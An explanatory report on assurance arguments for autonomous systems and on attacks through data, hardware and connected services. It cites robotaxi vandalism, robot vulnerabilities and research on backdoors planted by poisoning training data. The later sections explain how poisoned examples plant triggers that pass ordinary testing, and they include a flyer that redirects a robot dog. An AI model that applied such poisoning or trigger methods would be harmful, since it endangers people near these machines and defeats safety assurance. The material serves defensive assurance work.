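# Attacks on autonomous systems through data, hardware and connected systems, and how assurance arguments account for them

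## What are autonomous systems, and what is an assurance argument?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to choose its own actions, such as a driverless car, drone or delivery robot. An assurance argument is a written, structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. Someone has to make that case before the system is allowed to work among people. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. The methods for writing these arguments come largely from the study of accidents with causes such as worn parts, software mistakes and misread screens. Autonomous systems also face attackers, who can tamper with the data the systems learn from, the computers they run on, the inputs they perceive and the other systems they connect to.

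### Autonomy and assurance

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide by the UK government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), defines four basic terms. AI is the theory and techniques that let computers do tasks for which people or animals would normally need intelligence. A system has autonomy when it uses AI to decide for itself what to do. An autonomous system is one with AI components that make this possible. Assurance provides "a compelling case" that people can trust a system or an algorithm.

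The definitions cover systems without a body, such as a program that watches social media posts and raises security alerts. They exclude machines that are merely highly automated, because those can respond only to situations that a programmer foresaw. People want autonomous systems because they can respond to unforeseen situations, but this ability also makes their behaviour hard to predict and therefore hard to vouch for.

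A hypothetical fleet of delivery robots carries parcels along city pavements at walking pace. Each robot has cameras, and a trained model detects pedestrians, kerbs and obstacles in the images. A single onboard graphics processor, a chip that does many calculations in parallel, runs the model and plans the route. The company sends new software and models to the fleet from the cloud, and a remote operator can take control of a robot that gets stuck.

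### How a model learns, and what stands in for its specification

The model in such a robot is a mathematical function that turns an input (a camera image) into an output (a box around each person). Nobody writes its rules by hand. Dstl's *Machine learning*, a page for beginners, explains the difference between written and learned rules with two robot mice in a maze. A programmer gives one mouse a list of rules for exploring, and it does well until it meets an obstacle the programmer didn't anticipate. The other mouse starts with no rules, is lost for many runs, and gradually develops its own in a form that people would not recognise as rules.

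The pedestrian model learns from street images that people have labelled by drawing a box around every pedestrian. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the labels and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the error. A formula called the loss function scores the errors, so developers can penalise some mistakes more heavily than others. Dstl gives the example of reading a stop sign as a 50 miles per hour speed limit. A separate batch of images, the validation set, helps to catch a model that relies on the wrong feature, such as a model meant to find tanks that responds to anything green. A final batch, the test set, measures how well the model performs on images that were not used earlier. The developers then usually freeze the model and install it in the robot, where it processes new images without learning from them.

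Reinforcement learning uses a reward for good outcomes instead of labels, and unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes learning from labelled examples before deployment as the main kind in autonomous systems. Some systems also keep learning after deployment. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, largely leaves these out. An assurance argument for such a system would have to show that every possible later change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

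Conventional software starts from a written specification, and engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Pedestrian detection can't be fully specified this way, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a person. Adelard argues more generally that if someone could state the correct output for every input, they could probably build the function without AI. So developers write a broad requirement, such as identifying the people in an image, and rely on training examples to convey the rest.

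Hawkins and colleagues give an example of a written requirement that is precise enough to test. Their driverless car must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away, in their correct positions. For the model, this means that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. But the model still has to learn what a pedestrian looks like from labelled images.

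Dstl says that training data "partially expresses requirements", while Adelard goes further and says that it "provides the specification". Dstl's wording fits better, because the loss function and the choice of algorithm also express some of the developers' intentions. On either view, an inspector cannot read the model to learn what it will do. A developer also cannot fix one mistake in isolation, because retraining can change the model's behaviour on every input. Anyone who can alter the training data can alter what the model learns as correct, which is the basis of data poisoning.

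Researchers are trying to restore some of the missing specification. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts. For each true state *x* of the system, such as a robot's real distance from the kerb, a contract *M* gives a set *M(x)* of readings that the perception model may return. Engineers can then analyse the robot's steering against every reading in the set, without knowing how the model works inside. The weak point is the assumption that the model's readings stay within the set. The model is too complex for a proof of this, so the researchers check it on samples of inputs and outputs, and only for a stated part of the environment.

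*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a broader proposal. Large general-purpose AI models would draft candidate requirements from material now scattered across regulations, incident reports and expert knowledge, and consistency checks and human reviewers would then filter the drafts. This is a research agenda, and evaluators cannot yet rely on it.

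### Claims, reasoning and evidence

Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ...", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A good safety case for delivery robots on the wide pavements of one city therefore gives little reason to think the same robots are safe on a country road.

Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, divide an argument into claims, which are statements put forward for acceptance, evidence, which is the basis for accepting them, and the reasoning that links the two. A miniature example for the delivery robots, with invented figures, has three lines:

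- Claim: in daylight, a robot detects a pedestrian in its path early enough to stop.
- Reasoning: the robot needs two metres to stop, so a model that reliably detects pedestrians at three metres or more leaves enough room.
- Evidence: in 10,000 test images of pedestrians between three and ten metres away, taken on the streets where the robots will work, the model missed two people.

The example depends on several things that it does not justify. The brakes have to work, the test images have to resemble what the robots will encounter, and the model on the robot has to be the one that the developers tested. Bloomfield and colleagues use "assumption" to mean a claim asserted without justification. A full argument treats the important assumptions as claims and supports each with evidence.

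It also breaks up claims that are too vague to test, such as the claim that a system is "adequately secure", which no single piece of evidence could support or refute. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore give authors a small set of permitted steps: making a claim more precise, splitting it into parts, replacing it with a claim about something equivalent, or deriving it by calculation or proof. Authors apply these steps until evidence can settle each remaining claim directly.

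The current international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (IEEE, 2022), sets minimum requirements for their structure but none for the quality of their contents, so a case can meet the standard and still make an unsound argument.

### Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

Some of the evidence in an assurance argument is about how people developed the system. It includes their procedures, records showing that staff followed them, and the supplier's track record. Dstl calls this process-based assurance. Product-based assurance uses evidence from the finished system, gathered through tests, trials and experience in service. Dstl expects an assurance case to contain both.

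So do the first global regulations for fully driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the driving system's life, which is process evidence. They must also demonstrate the driving system's performance in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring it after deployment. According to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach depends heavily on the quality of the assurance argument.

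Both kinds of evidence are weaker for a trained model than for ordinary software. Good practice in conventional development works because each stage catches faults from the stage before. Adelard doubts that this can work when no engineer designed the behaviour. Testing is limited because there are too many possible inputs, such as camera images, to test them all, and a model that is right about two similar images may be wrong about one that lies between them.

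Assurance produces confidence in a system, but Dstl states explicitly that it guarantees neither trustworthiness nor complete safety. Dstl also wants developers to search for evidence against their own system, and suspects that those who find none have not looked hard enough. How much confidence a system needs depends on its use. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, requires confidence in a system to match the reliance that people place on it. Thousands of robots in service for years need more evidence than a handful on a short trial. Dstl admits that nobody has yet settled how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk.

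### The levels of an argument

A claim about a whole robot depends on claims about its parts and its surroundings. Dstl arranges these in a diagram with seven elements. Requirements, data and computing hardware form the base, with the algorithm above them, followed by integration, the system and the system-of-systems. Legal and ethical considerations underlie all seven, and potential adversarial action runs alongside every level.

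- Requirements state what the system is for. For autonomous systems they are often vague, and they shape the details of the design only indirectly. If the delivery company's requirements never mention attackers, its testers have no reason to look for them.
- Data means the training and test examples, their labels, and the way people collected and processed them. Dstl wants all of it under configuration control, which protects it from unrecorded changes. An adversary who alters a small amount of data can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.
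- Computing hardware runs the model, and an error in the hardware can become an error in the model's output. The chip on a robot often stores numbers less precisely than the machines that trained the model, so Dstl advises developers to run most tests on the chip that the robot will use. Deliberate disturbance of that chip can also make it compute something wrong.
- The algorithm turns inputs into outputs, and in the robots it is the trained model. Dstl counts hostile inputs as part of the operational domain, the range of inputs that the algorithm should expect in use. An argument that claims good performance in operation therefore has to cover them.
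- Integration connects the algorithm to the rest of the machine. It may supply a stand-in when a camera fails, compare the outputs of several algorithms, or add a simple monitor that brings the robot to a halt. Algorithms that share training data can share a weakness, and an attacker needs to find it only once.
- The system is the complete robot as its users meet it, in the environment for which its makers designed it. A halt is safe in a parking space and unsafe on a level crossing, so the argument has to say what "safe" means in each place. Protection has to extend to the robot at rest, for example overnight in a depot.
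- The system-of-systems takes in the other robots, the cloud service, the operator's control station and any other machines on the pavement. Systems that work well alone can produce unexpected results together, and it may be unclear which one to change. Robots that always give way would be easy for anyone to obstruct on purpose.

An argument about one level relies on claims about the others. For instance, the method of Hawkins and colleagues covers only the machine-learning component and takes the surrounding system's safety requirements as given, so someone else has to show that those requirements are right.

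### Accidents and attacks

Engineers usually use "safety" for protection against unintentional harm and "security" for protection against intentional harm, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies the same convention to AI. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001), the security specialist Bruce Schneier illustrates the practical difference with two imaginary computers. On "Murphy's computer", things go wrong at random. On "Satan's computer", a phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham, an intelligent adversary makes things go wrong "at the worst possible time".

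Suppose that a camera fault blinds a delivery robot for one second, on average once in 1,000 hours, and that a pedestrian is close in front of the robot 1% of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in 100,000 hours. If an attacker can cause the same second of blindness at will, the attacker can wait for a pedestrian, and every successful attempt is dangerous. How often this happens depends on whether somebody wants to do it and is able to, so neither the 1,000 hours nor the 1% helps an evaluator estimate it.

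Attackers also target an argument's assumptions. Engineers ordinarily promise that a system will work if its environment meets certain conditions. According to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), the essence of security engineering is that the environment "actively seeks to invalidate the ...". In the three-line example, the model missed two pedestrians in 10,000 images, which gives an estimated chance failure rate of one in 5,000. But if both pedestrians had the same pattern on their coats, an attacker could use that pattern to make the robot miss a pedestrian at will.

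Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that "systems are not safe if they are not secure", and call for security-informed safety, which counts deliberate attacks among the causes of dangerous events. Organisations often have separate teams for safety and security. According to *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019), safety engineers tend to value openness and assume a well-meaning operator, while security engineers regard hiding information as a legitimate defence. The two groups can therefore disagree about who should be allowed to read the assurance argument.

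## Who attacks autonomous systems, and why?

An assurance argument that covers attackers needs a threat model, a statement of what an adversary wants, knows and can reach, because the word "attacker" alone is too vague to test a design against. For example, a lock on a delivery robot's electronics may stop a rival company that wants to copy the software, but not a teenager who wants to see the robot fall over.

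### Adversaries and their aims

Dstl lists rogue nations, terrorist organisations, criminals and inquisitive hobbyists as attackers. Competitors, protesters and owners also have reasons to interfere, and each group has its own kind of access.

- States want to disable an opponent's machines in wartime and to gather information at any time. They can pay specialists and wait years for a result. Alias Robotics' *Insecure Humanoids*, a security company's account of work it presented in 2025, describes how humanoid robots from the Chinese maker Unitree could become platforms for espionage. That is a finding about what the robots make possible, and it does not show that any state has used them this way.
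- Terrorists want injury, damage and fear. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, imagined one who needs only tape and walking shoes: a few pieces on a stop sign make a driverless car read it as a green light, and the same trick at the largest junctions paralyses a city. The scenario extrapolates from laboratory research on altered signs.
- Criminals want money. Dstl mentions extortion, and a company whose whole fleet has stopped loses income every hour, which gives it a reason to pay.
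- Competitors may want to copy a product or discredit it. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe model extraction, in which someone queries a model many times and uses the answers to reproduce it. They also describe aims less dramatic than a crash, such as slowing a system down, flooding it with false alarms or making it less accurate. Such sabotage would suit a rival, because customers would probably blame poor engineering.
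- Protesters usually want to stop a machine and be noticed. In autumn 2026 a man in Denver repeatedly trapped driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, with traffic cones and threw eggs at them. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that the man's car was registered to a company that provides cars for drivers working for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo. A grievance about jobs would fit, but nobody has confirmed the motive.
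- Hobbyists and security researchers want to find out how a machine works, and some earn money by reporting flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the researcher Olivier Laflamme received $6,700 in rewards for showing that a stranger within Bluetooth range could take over Unitree's G1 humanoid. Dstl's concern is the hobbyist who causes harm by accident.
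- Owners may want to remove a speed limit or unlock a function they haven't paid for. They have the machine in their hands for as long as they like, and they may not think of themselves as attackers at all.

An attacker can get the same access to a machine as any other owner by buying one. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher known as tokay0 bought two Shark robot vacuum cleaners, extracted a digital certificate from one and used it to control the other. A threat model that assumes only employees and thieves have physical access would not cover this kind of attack.

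Lack of skill is also becoming less of a barrier to attackers. In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when researchers pointed them at the code without hints. These bugs were in ordinary software, so the result doesn't show how often the models would find bugs in robots. But robots run a lot of ordinary software, and a threat model that assumes a hobbyist can't find such bugs may soon be out of date.

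### Why these machines attract attackers

Someone who breaks into a robot can read, alter or delete files, as on an office network, and can also move a heavy object among people. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has published an advisory on three serious flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Because of one flaw, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in, and the advisory listed no fix.

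Researchers have demonstrated the physical effect on stage and in the laboratory. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a test, shared at the robotics conference IROS 2026, in which a hacked robot stabbed a mock human hand. At a security conference in Taiwan the same year, researchers from the security company VicOne showed a robot dog a picture of a smiling woman, to which its model normally responded with a heart gesture. When they laid a flyer with bold text about combat over the picture, the dog raised its fists instead, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. The people who staged both attacks also chose the robot and the setting, so the results show that such harm is possible but give little evidence of how often an outsider could cause it.

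Fleets consist of many copies of one design, so one flaw can affect all of them. If each of 1,000 delivery robots is out of order 0.1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, then on average one is out of order at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are is about one in nine million. This calculation doesn't apply to a flaw in their common software, because whoever can stop one robot may be able to stop all 1,000. With the Shark certificate, for example, an attacker could send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud service. During 24 hours in one region, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, and about 674,000 of them gave the kind of reply associated with the command function. That second figure indicates how many vacuums the flaw might have exposed, but the researcher took control only of the second purchased vacuum.

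In San Francisco, identical machines have failed together without any attacker. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars could not handle junctions where the traffic lights were out, and they caused gridlock. On 4 July 2026 they stopped in traffic lanes again, among the crowds and cars around the fireworks. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, quotes a letter in which the city's mayor blamed them for "ultimately bringing traffic to a standstill". An attacker who could recreate the conditions that make one car fail could expect others nearby to fail in the same way.

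Attackers often don't have to be nearby. Operators connect their machines to networks for maintenance, monitoring and upgrades, and Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of American workshops, call this access a key enabler of attacks from anywhere in the world. The parts that make a machine autonomous also run on a lot of conventional software, which has the usual flaws. Defenders have to protect all of it because an attacker needs only one way in.

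Delivery robots and driverless taxis also operate in public places with no staff beside them. Passers-by can study how a machine reacts, try something, and come back the next day. A remote operator may see an attack but be unable to help. One night in May 2026, two people attacked a stationary Waymo in San Francisco while a passenger sat in the front seat. The passenger told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that for about ten minutes, while the attackers shattered the windscreen, he couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car.

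The caution that protects people from accidents also gives attackers a simple way to control a system. Dstl warns that people could easily "game" a purely "benevolent" design, one that always gives way, and so prevent it from doing its job. The Denver man did roughly this when he pulled his car in front of the taxi, which stopped, and then set out cones, which Waymo's software treats as marking areas it must not enter. He needed no computer, and he could have learned all he needed to know about the software by watching the cars. Making cars sometimes drive past cones could counter this tactic, but it would endanger the road workers whom cones protect. Stopping is also the usual response to a fault, but being in a stationary car put the passenger in San Francisco in danger.

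Learned behaviour is hard to inspect, which helps to hide tampering. Trained models also make mistakes without any interference, so a planted mistake can pass for an ordinary one. Smith and Ingram reproduce a research example in which a model recognises stop signs correctly unless they have a yellow square on them, in which case it identifies them as speed limit signs. Tests without yellow squares would not reveal the problem. For an attacker who wants to remain unknown, this is an advantage over cutting a brake cable, which leaves visible evidence of sabotage.

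Developers also depend on data and models from strangers. Collecting and labelling enough data is expensive, so most organisations use public or commercial datasets, and many start from a model somebody else trained. Smith and Ingram give cases in which real attackers exploited this dependence. In late 2022 someone published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for machine learning. Developers' computers installed the false package automatically, and it sent usernames and private files to the attacker. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, that could run an attacker's program on the computer of anyone who opened them. A year later people were still finding models there that exploited the same weakness.

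### Interference with robotaxis

Most reports of attacks on robotaxis come from police, passengers and bystanders, and describe crude methods. In August 2025, prosecutors in San Francisco charged a man with felony vandalism over four incidents involving Waymo cars. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) describes an arrest in Los Angeles in July 2026, after a bystander filmed a man apparently attacking a Waymo. Such reports over-represent attacks that happen in front of cameras and leave visible damage.

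The Denver case illustrates how much official figures can leave out. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* cites a police report that attributes at least 30 incidents to one man since Waymo began its service there in September 2026. But a spokesman for the district attorney said that without damage, the office did not believe a crime had taken place. A count of prosecutions would therefore omit all of these incidents, although each was a deliberate and successful attempt to stop an autonomous vehicle.

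Tangermann and Stumpf both draw on the same article in the *Denver Post*, so their accounts do not confirm each other. Tangermann puts the total cost of the incidents at roughly $2,000, but Stumpf writes that Waymo has had to pay up to $2,000 to clean the cars. Neither gives the number of trips in Denver. Waymo's total of more than 270 million driverless miles covers all its cities and several years, so dividing the 30 incidents by it would understate the rate in Denver.

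Waymo holds the most detailed evidence of the San Francisco attack, the car's video, and refused the passenger's request for it. Barmann reports that police couldn't seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. Police recorded the event as "malicious mischief", so a researcher who searched police data for attacks on passengers might never find it. Operators hold the best records and have commercial reasons not to publish them, which matters to an evaluator who relies on an operator's incident history.

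### Jamming and spoofing of drones

The clearest example of states attacking unmanned machines comes from war. Throughout 2025, Russian and Ukrainian forces jammed the satellite-navigation signals that drones use by transmitting radio noise. They also spoofed these signals by sending counterfeit ones that make a drone miscalculate its position. Both sides steered some drones through long optical fibres instead of by radio. A fibre adds weight and can snag or break, so its use is good indirect evidence that jamming was a routine problem.

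Nobody outside the two armies can count these attacks reliably. Each army has reasons to exaggerate its successes and conceal its losses. A drone that doesn't return may have been jammed, been shot down or run out of battery, and the wreck is often out of reach. Many of the drones also have a human pilot, so even an exact count would include attacks on systems that aren't autonomous. The war does show that a capable adversary will attack a machine's inputs on a large scale when the stakes are high enough.

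### Flaws in robots and their online services

The public record on home and workplace robots consists largely of flaws that researchers found before any known abuse. One example is the Shark vulnerability, which SharkNinja fixed in its cloud service in July 2026. There is no public evidence that criminals used it. Unitree added a missing ownership check to its cloud service the same month, before Laflamme published. Laflamme thinks a hacked G1 could pass the attack on to the next one in range, but tested this on only two robots in one room.

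On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the results of the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby, such as by Bluetooth | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
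| Robot-specific, attackable over a network with no login and no action by a user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot-specific, with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot-specific, with possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only eight of the 1,134 records describe an attack that requires someone to touch the hardware. The share with a confirmed fix is 90% for AI software, far higher than for robots. An evaluator can reasonably conclude that remote access deserves early attention and that a known flaw in a robot may remain unfixed.

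The figures count published flaws, not attacks. Somebody had to look for each flaw, find it and make it public, so popular and affordable robots probably appear more often than machines few researchers can buy. A flaw counts once whether it affects a million vacuums or ten laboratory robots. The group made the judgement about physical safety itself, and it stresses that these are not proven attacks. VicOne, which helped to build the database, sells security for vehicles and robots, and researchers from a VicOne laboratory organise the group's public event, the Robotic Hacking Village. The company benefits when robots look insecure, though that is no reason to reject the counts.

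Comparing databases over time is even riskier. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* announced an earlier collection of more than 280 flaws, compared with the 255 robot-specific records of 2026. The difference does not show that robots have become safer, because the earlier collection included weaknesses (defects that might contribute to an attack) as well as vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit directly.

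### Have attackers used training data or computing hardware?

None of these field incidents went through an autonomous system's training data or computing hardware. The evidence for both routes comes from research. Smith and Ingram report real criminal activity where they know of it, as with PyTorch and Hugging Face, but they cite experiments for poisoned data and attacks on AI chips. Their survey covers AI in general and is not a register of incidents, so it can't rule out cases that were unpublished or that they missed.

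The PyTorch and Hugging Face cases come closest to a poisoning attack on an autonomous system. They show that attackers can get malicious files into the supply chain developers use to build their models. However, the attackers' purpose was to run programs on developers' computers or steal information from them, and no one has shown that they tried to change what a car or robot would learn. Besides access, a poisoning attack requires someone who wants a particular wrong behaviour, and that behaviour must survive training, testing and installation.

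On one reading, the threat is still unproven, although Comiter wrote in 2019 that the danger was "already here". Smith and Ingram point out that academic attacks often leave out the conditions of real operation and may fail in practice. Someone who already has access to a computer system can also usually achieve the same end more simply. In 2026, the people who stopped robotaxis in Denver and broke their windows in San Francisco used cones, eggs and their hands, and attackers who can succeed by such simple means have little reason to learn about training data.

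Alternatively, the record may be empty because such attacks are hard to notice. Eggs on a windscreen are obvious, but a model that misreads one sign under rare conditions looks like a model with an ordinary fault, and a disturbed chip may compute correctly again a moment later. How strongly an empty record counts as evidence against attacks depends on how likely investigators were to recognise one. Suppose ten attacks had taken place and investigators had a 50% chance of recognising each, independently of the others. The chance of recording none would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so an empty record would be strong evidence that the ten attacks never happened. With a 5% chance of recognition, it would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and an empty record would be very weak evidence.

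Nobody knows how likely an attack is to be recognized as one, but for poisoning and hardware faults the chance is probably low, because crash investigators do not normally look for backdoors. The lack of recorded attacks of this kind is therefore evidence against frequent, conspicuous ones, but hardly any evidence against a few careful ones. The record also comes from a period in which attackers still have easier options. If operators learn to deal with cones and close the holes in their cloud services, a determined adversary will have more reason to try attacking the data or the chip.

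An assurance argument can use a clean incident history as evidence only if it also explains how the operator would have detected an attack. For the delivery robots, that would mean keeping the camera images from before each failure, a copy of the exact model that was running and a record of where its training data came from. Investigators could then run those images through that model on another chip. If the mistake recurred, they would examine the model and its data, and if it did not, they would have reason to examine the original hardware.

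## What can an attacker do through the training data?

An attacker who adds or changes examples in a training set can alter a model's behaviour without touching the finished machine. The model may perform worse, or it may acquire a backdoor triggered by a particular object, word or posture. Researchers have planted backdoors in a real robot arm with only two poisoned recordings per task, although that result has serious qualifications.

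### Where poisoned data can enter

Training data usually passes through several organisations before a model learns from it, and each of them has a chance to change it.

- Public datasets. *CBV* (2026), which presents an attack on models that process images and text together, assumes an attacker who builds a poisoned dataset, publishes it in a public repository and waits for developers to download it. This attacker knows nothing about the developers' models and has no influence over their training.
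- Labelling. Outside contractors often supply the examples for fine-tuning, a further round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular job. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that an adversary could infiltrate such a contractor, but that researchers know less about how practical this is than about tampering with the public web.
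- Demonstrations. Many robot arms learn by copying recordings of people who steer them by remote control. According to Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, some of these recordings come from crowdsourced workers, and nothing in the training process checks what the recorded movements mean.
- Data from the fleet. If the delivery company retrains its model on images that its robots send back, a stranger can contribute to the training set by staging scenes in front of the cameras. For instance, someone could stick the same mark on every bollard that the robots pass at full speed. How well this would work depends on which images the company keeps and how it labels them.
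- Pretrained models. Van Wonderen (2026), in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*, quotes a warning from Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may end up with one that a third party trained. The buyer of such a model usually can't examine the data behind it.

A contributor to a dataset controls only some of the examples. The supplier of a finished model also controls how the model is trained, and some of the strongest results depend on that control.

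### How training creates a backdoor

Training reduces the average error over all the examples, and the algorithm has no way to tell which of them came from an attacker. If a fraction ρ of the examples is poisoned, the quantity that training reduces is a weighted sum of two losses:

L(θ) = (1 − ρ) · C(θ) + ρ · P(θ)

C(θ) = the average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over the clean examples

P(θ) = the average of ℓ(f(x′; θ), y′) over the poisoned examples

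The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the model, and f(x; θ) is the model's output for the input x.
- x is an ordinary input, such as a street image, and y is the output that the developers want for it.
- x′ is an input that contains the trigger, and y′ is the output that the attacker wants for it.
- ℓ is the loss function, applied to one example at a time.
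- ρ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of all examples. Two poisoned recordings among 202 give a ρ of about 1%.

Two robot studies state their attacks in this form. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) adds the clean and poisoned losses with equal weight. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts an adjustable weight on the clean loss. An attacker who only contributes data can't choose these weights, because the share of poisoned examples determines them.

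A small ρ gives the model only limited protection. Suppose, using invented figures, that training has reduced the average loss on clean examples to 0.02, while the average loss on poisoned examples is still 5. At a ρ of 1%, the clean examples contribute about 0.02 to the total loss and the poisoned ones contribute 0.05. Most of the remaining loss comes from 1% of the data, so the algorithm can reduce the total further by fitting those examples.

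The poisoned examples are easy to fit because the trigger appears in them and almost nowhere else, which makes it a very reliable predictor of the attacker's output. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as learning a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's behaviour, which leaves its responses to clean inputs intact.

Ordinary accuracy stays high because the test set measures only the model's responses to clean inputs. If the trigger is a pattern that occurs naturally in one street image out of 100,000, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 10% chance of containing it. Even if it did, the developers would see only one error in 10,000.

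Clean and poisoned examples sometimes require conflicting adjustments to the model. In simulation with 1% poisoned data, Huang and colleagues found that these adjustments conflicted about 68% of the time under ordinary mixed training. The hidden behaviour in their study was a long sequence of movements, which is harder to learn from a few examples than a single wrong output. Raising the share of poisoned data helps the attacker plant the behaviour but can also damage normal performance, which might reveal the attack.

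### Degradation, backdoors and labels that look right

Poisoned training data can also make a system perform worse in general, without any trigger. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) attacks a world model, the part of some robots that predicts what will happen after each possible action. The poisoned data makes the robot perform worse while the world model stays close to a clean one. A backdoor may cause no loss of quality for performance tests to find. These tests can reveal a large general loss of quality, but they won't show that somebody caused it.

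Attackers also differ in whether they change the labels. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) describes an attack through openly shared robot data, in which the poisoned recordings pair a trigger word with a command to move to one fixed pose, whatever the task. A reviewer who watched such a recording could notice that the movement doesn't match the instruction. In a clean-label attack, attackers change only the input, and only in examples where the output they want is already the correct one.

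*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes a clean-label attack in a simulated car-racing game. Behaviour cloning means training a policy, the model that chooses the actions, to copy an expert's recorded choices. Here the expert was a computer program, and the policy chose between five actions, such as accelerating, braking and turning left. The researchers added a small red square to one corner of images in which the expert had accelerated. The attack is called clean-label because every label remained true, since the expert had accelerated at that moment.

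The researchers marked 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. The policy then accelerated in about 96% of the images that contained the square, compared with 31% for a policy trained without poisoning. Its average score in normal driving was 839 points, against 841 for the clean policy, so the score would have given a developer no reason to suspect it. Normal driving deteriorated sharply only when the researchers marked more than about 70% to 80% of the acceleration images.

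In the same experiment, the trigger's effect depended heavily on its timing. When the square appeared in 100 randomly chosen images of a run, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. When the researchers instead used the 100 appearances at moments when the policy would otherwise almost certainly have done something other than accelerate, such as turn in a bend, the average fell to about −4,700, with large differences between runs. An evaluator who tested the trigger at random moments would have concluded that it was almost harmless.

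Kalra and colleagues inserted the square directly into the images that the policy received, and the car existed only in a game, so their result doesn't show that a red sticker beside a real road would work. Checking every label would still not prevent this attack, because no label is wrong.

### Two poisoned demonstrations per task

Huang and colleagues tried to make a robot arm complete a whole task chosen by the attacker, which is harder than making it fail. They used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. For each of four tabletop tasks, they trained it on 200 clean demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones. The trigger was an extra blue cup on the table. Whenever the cup was there, the arm was supposed to ignore its instruction, pick up the cup and place it stably on a white plate.

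The team ran 20 trials of each task without the cup and 20 with it. They also ran an unpoisoned policy 20 times on each task without the cup.

| Instructed task | Unpoisoned policy, no cup: task completed | Poisoned policy, no cup: task completed | Poisoned policy, cup present: attacker's goal reached | Poisoned policy, cup present: instructed task failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a blue bowl on a white plate | 15 | 14 | 12 | 16 |
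| Put a toy apple in a blue bowl | 14 | 14 | 8 | 20 |
| Put a yellow cup in a blue tray | 14 | 14 | 12 | 18 |
| Two-step task with apple, bowl and tray | 7 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| Total out of 80 | 50 | 48 | 46 | 72 |

With the trigger present, the arm reached the attacker's goal in 46 of 80 trials and failed its instructed task in 72. Without the trigger, the poisoned policy still failed 32 of 80 tasks, so the trigger cannot be the cause of all 72 failures. A fairer estimate of its effect is the difference, about 40 extra failures in 80 trials, which is still large and far too large to be due to chance.

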